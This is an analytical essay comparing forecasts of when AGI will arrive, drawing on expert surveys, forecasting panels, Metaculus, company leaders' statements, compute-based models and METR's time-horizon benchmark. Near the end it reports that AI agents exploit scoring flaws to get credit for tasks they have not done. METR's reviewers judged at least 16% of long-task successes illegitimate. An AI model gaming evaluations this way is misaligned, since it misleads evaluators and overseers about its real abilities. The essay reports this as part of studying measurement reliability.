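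A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so AI Impacts looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for this would make the median forecast earlier. Reaching more people at frontier developers would probably have the same effect. They are likely to be underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the six venues.

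The direct evidence therefore suggests that non-response makes the dates slightly late, if anything. This evidence is incomplete, because AI Impacts devotes most of its defence to answers about human extinction. For example, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk as everyone else, but that is little evidence of when they expected such AI.

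There is also no strong reason to think that people who are good at building AI are good at predicting its progress. AI Impacts calls the survey answers rough estimates, and argues that policymakers have to rely on somebody's guesses. That is a reasonable argument for running the survey, but it doesn't justify planning around 2042 in particular.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The experts come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions, mostly on world events. Because the institute uses a standing panel, a change in the answers is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds than it would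 be with a new sample each time.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates assume that AGI arrives, so they are earlier than unconditional medians would be. Someone who gave the experts' median answer to both questions would put the chance of AGI arriving by 2050 at only 40%, though the two medians may come from different people.

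The institute's strict definition, by contrast, makes the dates later. It requires AI to overtake people in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single exception, perhaps psychotherapy or diplomacy, could delay the date. A panellist could expect AI to transform most office work in the 2030s and still answer 2050.

A single median hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A government that consulted three of these experts could easily get a different picture from one that consulted another three. Even so, most of the forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies predicted.

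Expert panel results can also be misreported. Forecasters in LEAP estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. *Introducing LEAP* originally summarised the answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of panellists choosing "rapid" is not the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23%, despite seeing no chance that a majority will choose "rapid". So would one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. The institute has since corrected the wording in its report.

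No laboratory test can settle whether AI progress has been "rapid", so panellists predict one another's judgements, which the institute can count as votes. However, this means they have to forecast their colleagues' standards as well as the technology. The same is true of the AGI question, because it depends on most of the panel agreeing.

Panellists may not spend long on each answer. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, calls his forecasts for it "rushed" in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

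### Metaculus

Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus. For a question about a date, each member enters a probability distribution and can revise it whenever there is news. The site combines the members' current distributions, giving recent ones more weight, and publishes the median of the result. Staff later settle the question by comparing events with its published criteria.

Metaculus rewards accuracy with scores based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a member believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.61. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, it is 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or −0.76. Her expected score is highest when she reports what she believes. This incentive is weaker for AGI questions, because forecasters might not be scored for decades.

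Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for AGI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even for the version that requires robotics. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed median forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900), which were about two and six years away. The time remaining on the second, harder question therefore seems to have stopped shrinking, but the 2025 figure is too rounded to show whether the forecast date moved later by a few months or by two years.

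The two dates are much earlier than the survey medians partly because the targets are much easier. Both questions are also about when a system will be tested and publicly announced. A developer could have a system that would pass every test but never run all four, or could keep the system for internal use. The "weakly general" date may therefore depend as much on whether someone runs the tests as on progress in AI.

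A large crowd is less reassuring than it looks if its members follow one another. Suppose each of 1,800 forecasters is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the typical error of the average is 10/√1,800 years, or about three months. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.25, the typical error of the average is

10 × √(0.25 + 0.75/1,800), or about five years.

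Recruiting another million forecasters would barely reduce it.

Metaculus members can see the crowd's forecast and read one another's comments, which encourages herding. Moving towards the crowd can also be sensible, because other people may know something useful. A site can hide the crowd's forecast while a question is new, but that does not help with questions that have been open for years.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent approaches. But researchers, panellists and Metaculus members read the same announcements and react to the same benchmarks, and some people belong to more than one group. Their agreement is some evidence that the shift is real, but less than three independent measurements would provide.

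A more basic weakness of AGI forecasts is that their accuracy can't be checked directly, because no question about the date of AGI has ever been settled. Questions about the next year or two offer a partial check. Todd finds that experts and superforecasters expected slower progress over the past 18 months than actually occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But accuracy about next year's benchmarks may not carry over to forecasts for 2045, because those depend on obstacles that current systems have not yet reached.

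### Dates from company leaders

The people who run AI companies usually give much earlier dates than the panels do. These are some of their best-known forecasts.

| Leader | Made in | Capability | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Within three to six months |
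| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | The first AI agents "join the workforce" | Possibly in 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Systems start to approach AI with all of people's complicated capabilities | Over the next five to ten years |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | Probably 2025 |

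Most of these statements do not give a probability distribution. Amodei's "as early as 2026" gives the near end of a range but does not give a median, and he could have meant a 10% chance or a 40% chance. Altman's "few thousand days" is even less precise, since two thousand days from his essay is March 2030 and five thousand is mid-2038.

The capabilities being forecast are also hard to define. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, marks Amodei's forecast about code as missed, as well as Altman's about agents and one by Musk. But Anthropic reported in its own filing that Claude's share of contributions to the company's code was above 90% in September 2026. Whether Amodei was wrong or about a year early depends on whose code he meant. A survey or forecasting site would have had to specify whose code counted before anyone answered.

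Leaders choose which questions to answer, and journalists then select from those answers. A bold date makes a better headline than a wide range, so the forecasts people remember are probably more extreme than the leaders' full views. Researchers who answer a survey don't select the questions, and AI Impacts counts all their answers, including the unremarkable ones.

Leaders also have a financial interest in being believed, because the prospect of AGI helps their companies raise money. A chief executive faces little penalty for a bad forecast, since nobody scores his predictions and he can replace an old date with a new one.

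AI company leaders' financial interest is a good reason to discount what they say, but not to ignore it. They see unreleased models and training results months before outsiders do, which should help them most with forecasts a year or so ahead. It helps less with forecasts of AGI, where the main uncertainty is whether unsolved problems will turn out to be easy. Leaders with similar financial interests also give different dates. Hassabis and Musk both run companies that need enormous computing power, yet Hassabis's forecast was five to ten years later than Musk's.

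## Forecasts from computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Compute-based forecasts estimate when developers will have enough computation to train AGI, on the assumption that AI will keep improving as they train it with more. The forecasts derive a date from quantities such as spending and chip prices, several of which are measurable, whereas a survey respondent can give a date without explaining where it came from.

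According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the number of operations per second in a human brain. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000, and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

### The calculation

The modern version has four steps:

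1. Estimate the requirement, meaning how much computation it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of some starting year.
2. Project how much developers will spend on their largest training run and how much computation each dollar will buy. Multiplying the two gives physical compute.
3. Project algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, efficiency has doubled.
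4. Multiply physical compute by efficiency to get effective compute, and find the year in which it reaches the requirement.

Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. If the largest training run is 1,000 times too small, the gap closes in

ln 1,000 / ln 15 ≈ 2.6 years.

The table repeats the calculation with faster efficiency growth and slower spending, and with a much larger gap.

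| Assumption | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to close a 1,000x gap | Years to close a 1,000,000x gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5x | 3x | 15x | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Faster efficiency growth | 5x | 6x | 30x | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Slower spending growth | 2x | 3x | 6x | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Flat spending, better chips | 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | 4.8 | 9.6 |

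If the requirement is 1,000 times larger than expected, AGI arrives 2.6 years later in the top row and 4.8 years later in the bottom row. Faster growth therefore makes a forecast less sensitive to mistakes about the requirement, as long as the growth lasts.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. TAI stands for transformative AI, which AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, describes as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Nobody knew how much computation such a system would need, so Cotra took reference points, or anchors, from biology and gave each a weight.

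| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from infancy to peak productivity | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
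| Medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with hours or days of experience at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all our ancestors' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach its peak, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Machines learn less efficiently than children, so she raised the figure a thousandfold. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because somebody would probably have used them to build a hugely profitable system. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

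The three horizon anchors use the formula

training computation = F × H × D.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. H, the horizon, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to get one useful piece of feedback. D is how many pieces of feedback the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. If H is 32 seconds and D is 22 trillion, multiplying the three gives 7 × 10³⁰ operations, close to her short-horizon median.

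A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might not get it for a year. A feedback horizon of one year multiplies the computing requirement by a million. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

Cotra's original report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median from roughly 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

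Cotra made the 2022 update partly because she had originally pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Shorter horizons might also suffice for that work. She had also mistakenly estimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 at nearly ten times too low, a gap equal to about eight years of progress at the rate of improvement she assumed for chips. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she found that her January forecasts for AI's software engineering skills in 2026 already looked much too conservative.

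In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms of the method but values it for setting rough limits. The evolution anchor is a fairly persuasive upper limit. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about as much computation as Cotra estimates our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a thirtieth of a second. If training were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a primitive jellyfish. But an upper limit on the computation needed gives a latest date only if computing power keeps growing.

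### Davidson's compute-centric model

In Cotra's model, spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency follow trends that do not depend on what AI can do. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, keeps her estimates of the computing power required but lets AI affect the trends. In this model, as AI automates more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms and grows the economy, which leaves more money for training.

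Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

If effective compute grew about threefold a year through human effort alone, crossing the gap would take eight years. Including bottlenecks omitted from this calculation raised the estimate to 12 years, and including help from AI then cut it to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

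Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model. Feedback from AI research explains only part of the difference, because he also allowed for more spending on the largest training run and for automating work sooner by running AI on enormous amounts of computing power. His model leaves out shortages of training data and delays between developing a system and using it. It also assumes that a large enough training run with 2020 methods would have produced AGI, which excludes the possibility that AGI requires a new idea that no amount of computation can replace.

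### Measured growth since 2020

Effective compute has grown much faster than either Cotra or Davidson expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares their assumptions with Epoch AI's data and puts the actual growth at 10.7x a year, rather than the 3.6x they expected. They were close on spending and chip prices. Their largest mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has tripled every year.

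GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor was 100 billion times larger. With growth of 3.6x a year, a developer would reach that anchor in 20 years, by about 2040. With growth of 10.7x a year, it would take 11 years. Cotra's overall median was later than 2040 because she also gave weight to much higher anchors and didn't expect spending to keep growing so quickly.

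Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a fixed image test.

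Later research found that efficiency appears to grow up to ten times faster on some tasks than on others, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers have already made most of the easy improvements on old tasks like AlexNet's, while harder tasks leave more room for improvement. Distillation also makes efficiency harder to measure, because a small distilled model may match an older system with very little computation, even though it depends on a large model that had to be trained first.

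If physical compute grows fivefold a year, a 1,000x gap takes 3.7 years to close if algorithmic efficiency grows 1.3x a year (Cotra's figure), 2.6 years at 3x (Epoch AI's) and 2.0 years at 6x. The disagreement about efficiency shifts the AGI date by less than two years if the gap is 1,000x, and by much more if the gap is much larger.

John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). With physical compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Because the model assumes a fixed distance between 1% and 100% automation, this estimate lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. That change alone moved the date to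 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

Crox also tried more aggressive and more conservative inputs, some of which assumed slower growth, and reached dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. The 2026 date has clearly failed. The 2030 average is less empirical than it looks. Although the growth rates come from measurements, the 2.5% is a guess, as Crox more or less concedes, and it moved the forecast further than all the new data on growth did.

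Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from compute-centric models now fall in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to test these models as thoroughly as climate models are tested, by challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with results. Earlier, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for the growth of chip performance and efficiency. Using a range for each would have given more probability to early dates, and could have shown how much the forecast depended on the efficiency estimate.

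### Money, electricity and chips

The computation used in the largest training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year for long. Crox estimates that each year spending grows about 2.5x and computation per dollar improves by 35% to 60%. Longer training runs have also contributed to this growth, but a run that lasted for years would be out of date before it finished.

Crox expects money to become the main limit around 2030. By then, a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next generation of models, and about as much again to serve them to customers. Investors might pay that much if AGI looked very close, but probably not otherwise.

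There was little sign of such a limit in 2026, when Anthropic's computing bill was still growing rapidly, though more slowly than its revenue. That bill covers customers' use as well as training, so it does not show how fast the largest training run is growing.

Developers could also spend more of their existing budgets on a single training run. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, which is about 6% of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. Raising that share to half would make the run almost nine times larger. But OpenAI would have less computing left for customers and experiments, and it could make this change only once.

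Crox projected that electricity would be a less immediate obstacle. He estimated that a frontier training run in 2027 would need between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts, which he considered feasible, but he expected serious constraints on a run 10 to 100 times larger. A shortage of memory can also hold back AI computing, even when there are plenty of processors, because a processor sits idle if memory chips cannot supply it with data fast enough.

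A slowdown in the growth of effective compute matters most if AGI is still far away. Suppose AGI requires 1,000,000 times today's effective compute, which grows fifteenfold a year for three years and then only threefold a year because spending has levelled off. The gap closes in 8.2 years, compared with 5.1 years without the slowdown. A 1,000x gap would close before the slowdown began. Forecasters who expect spending to level off should therefore give more probability both to the next few years and to much later dates, and less to the years between.

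Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that compute growth would start slowing in about four years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) drops an earlier forecast that progress would be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025. It instead predicts faster progress, partly because AI has become more useful in AI research. The two predictions are compatible because better tools can speed up research for a while even as compute growth slows.

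### What the requirement measures

The measured trends do not show how much computation AGI needs. Cotra's estimate of that amount can rise even when training becomes more efficient. She had assumed that a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found that it should have ten times as much. Their finding made training more efficient, yet it raised her estimate because she had fixed the model's size in advance by comparison with the brain.

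Cotra's typical model has about 300 trillion parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 6,000 trillion pieces of data instead of 22 trillion, or about 270 times as much. Commenters on the 2022 update objected that a better way to train models should bring AGI closer. It would if the forecast fixed a level of performance and let developers choose the cheapest model that reached it. The objection seems right, and it weakens the case for using the brain's size as more than a loose guide.

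The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors altogether. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had plenty of time to find a better one. No such approach had appeared by 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. But his conclusion that 2050 was too late an estimate looks correct, because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

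The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues describes pretraining, but developers now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning. Redwood Research thought GPT-5's pretrained model was probably not much better than those of its predecessors, which suggests that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on pretraining would have missed much of this progress.

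Some of the gain may have come from an expansion of reinforcement learning that developers cannot repeat cheaply. If reinforcement learning uses 2% of a model's training computation, multiplying it by 50 only about doubles the total. Multiplying it by 50 again makes that new total about 26 times larger. Progress could therefore slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training, even if total computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

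The computation needed to run a model poses a similar problem. If a harder task takes ten times as much reasoning, the extra cost recurs every time the model does the task, whereas training is paid for once. A system might then meet a definition of AGI in a demonstration but cost more than the people it could replace.

Falling prices weaken this argument. If the cost of a given amount of reasoning drops threefold a year, then in about two years ten times as much reasoning will cost what the original amount costs now. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also says that inference scaling, or using more computation per answer, "wasn't as big as believed". If so, better models account for more of the recent improvement than was believed, and the cost of long reasoning is less likely to hold progress back.

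## Forecasts from trends in measured capability

Compute-based forecasts depend on a guess about how much computation AGI would take. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring what each new model can do and extending the trend, but they need a scale that models do not outgrow within a year or two. The best-known such scale comes from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete.

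### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counts a skilled person's working hours, not the time for which a model can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

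1. Collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The version in use since January 2026 has 228 of them. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take more than 16 hours.
2. Pay professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. Take the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If there are no reliable times for a task, use an expert's estimate.
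3. Turn the model into an agent and have it attempt each task six times. Check the successful attempts for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It is the same logistic curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of task length in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

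For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is 70 minutes, which implies that k is about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour one. Taken literally, it would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

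A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would therefore help with only some of the tasks it failed.

### The results from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

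The table combines values that METR published in January 2026 with later values from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
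| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Not given | Not applied |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours | Not given | Not applied |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | Not given | Not applied |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | Not given | Not applied |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes | Applied |
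| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes | Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes | Applied |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours | 90 minutes | Applied |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes | Applied |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours | Applied |

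METR describes the Mythos Preview result as "at least 16 hours", because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

Before the correction, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The corrected doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

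The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes were the main reason that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### From a doubling time to a date

A forecaster might want to know when AI will have a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours when METR tested it in March 2026. Reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at three rates, and how the answer changes with the starting value.

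| Starting value in March 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, METR's reported minimum | 10 months | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 8.5 hours, the low end of the interval | 13 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 55 hours, the high end of the interval | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 3.1 hours, the 80% horizon | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |

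Extrapolating from 16 hours gives a date between January 2027 and March 2028, depending on the trend. The starting value is uncertain, and that uncertainty affects the date about as much as the choice of trend does. Requiring 80% reliability delays the date by almost ten months at the four-month rate.

The four-month rate is the most defensible of the three for forecasting the next year or so. It is close to METR's corrected estimate for the period since 2023, whereas the seven-month rate gives a lot of weight to pre-2023 models and the 89-day rate is based on fewer models.

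None of these dates is a forecast of AGI, because there is no agreed time horizon at which a model becomes AGI. A forecaster who thought AGI required the ability to do year-long tasks (about 2,000 hours) would add another 3.6 doublings, or 14 months at the four-month rate. As with the computing requirement, the exact threshold changes the date less when growth is fast.

The data cannot show when the trend will end. METR found that exponential growth fitted its 2019–2025 results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early stages, and small differences in the data would give very different estimates of where it levels off.

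### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line if the horizon's doubling time is constant and curves upward if the doubling time is shrinking.

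The researchers compared eight candidate trends. One was a single straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and one used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola.

A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted later results. It first fitted each curve to only the early results (for METR's time horizons, those up to January 2024) and measured the curve's errors over the next six months. It then added the next result, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out.

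Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Some of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

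A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike in the work developers have recently trained them for. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a test for a change in the trend could have missed one.

Part of the speed-up in time horizons may come from the scale used to measure them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

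According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, which had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. A modest improvement in 2024 could have looked like a very fast one. But this effect cannot explain the acceleration in the ECI, which does not use task lengths.

It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again in 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview appeared to make six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. He used the index to predict a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around six. METR's estimates for an early version were only 17.4 and 3.1 hours, so converting index scores into time horizons can be quite misleading.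 More recently, METR's investigation at Anthropic found that scores on the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Continued acceleration would matter most for distant milestones. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 16 hours to a working month in 12 months, compared with 13.5 if every doubling takes four months. It reaches a working year in 21 months instead of 28. The formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, so it can't describe real progress that far ahead.

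Todd says many people expect this kind of growth because the planning and error correction needed for tasks that take weeks should also work for those that take months. One of his readers objected that a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project lasting years. The objection is persuasive because longer projects require new skills, such as deciding what to build, as well as more stamina.

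### How precise the measurements are

To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Metavert reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

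Cheating makes the results still less certain. An agent can exploit a flaw in the scoring to get credit for a task it has not done. Metavert reports that METR tried three ways of handling this for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have done some of the tasks honestly, while leaving the attempts out may remove the hardest tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The problem affects other models too, since METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

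The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for small numbers of human attempts, failures that METR had left out, and tasks that nobody had completed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects every task by the same percentage cancels out of a growth rate.

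Errors that grow with task length would not cancel out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and so would recent models' horizons. True progress would then be faster than the measured trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people. METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know a project. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone familiar with the code, could do in two hours.

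### Tidy tasks and real work

The engineer Steve Newman accepts that METR found a useful way to compare very different models on one scale, but denies that the trend gives a date for AGI. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, he objects that the tasks are tidy, isolated projects with clear success criteria. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any of the tasks seem to involve negotiating with a supplier or searching a large company's files for missing information.

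Newman also points out that human time is a poor guide to difficulty outside these fields. When he wrote, models could often complete 50-minute programming tasks but failed almost completely at visual puzzles that people solved in a few minutes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis made a similar objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, though they praised how carefully METR had assembled its problems.

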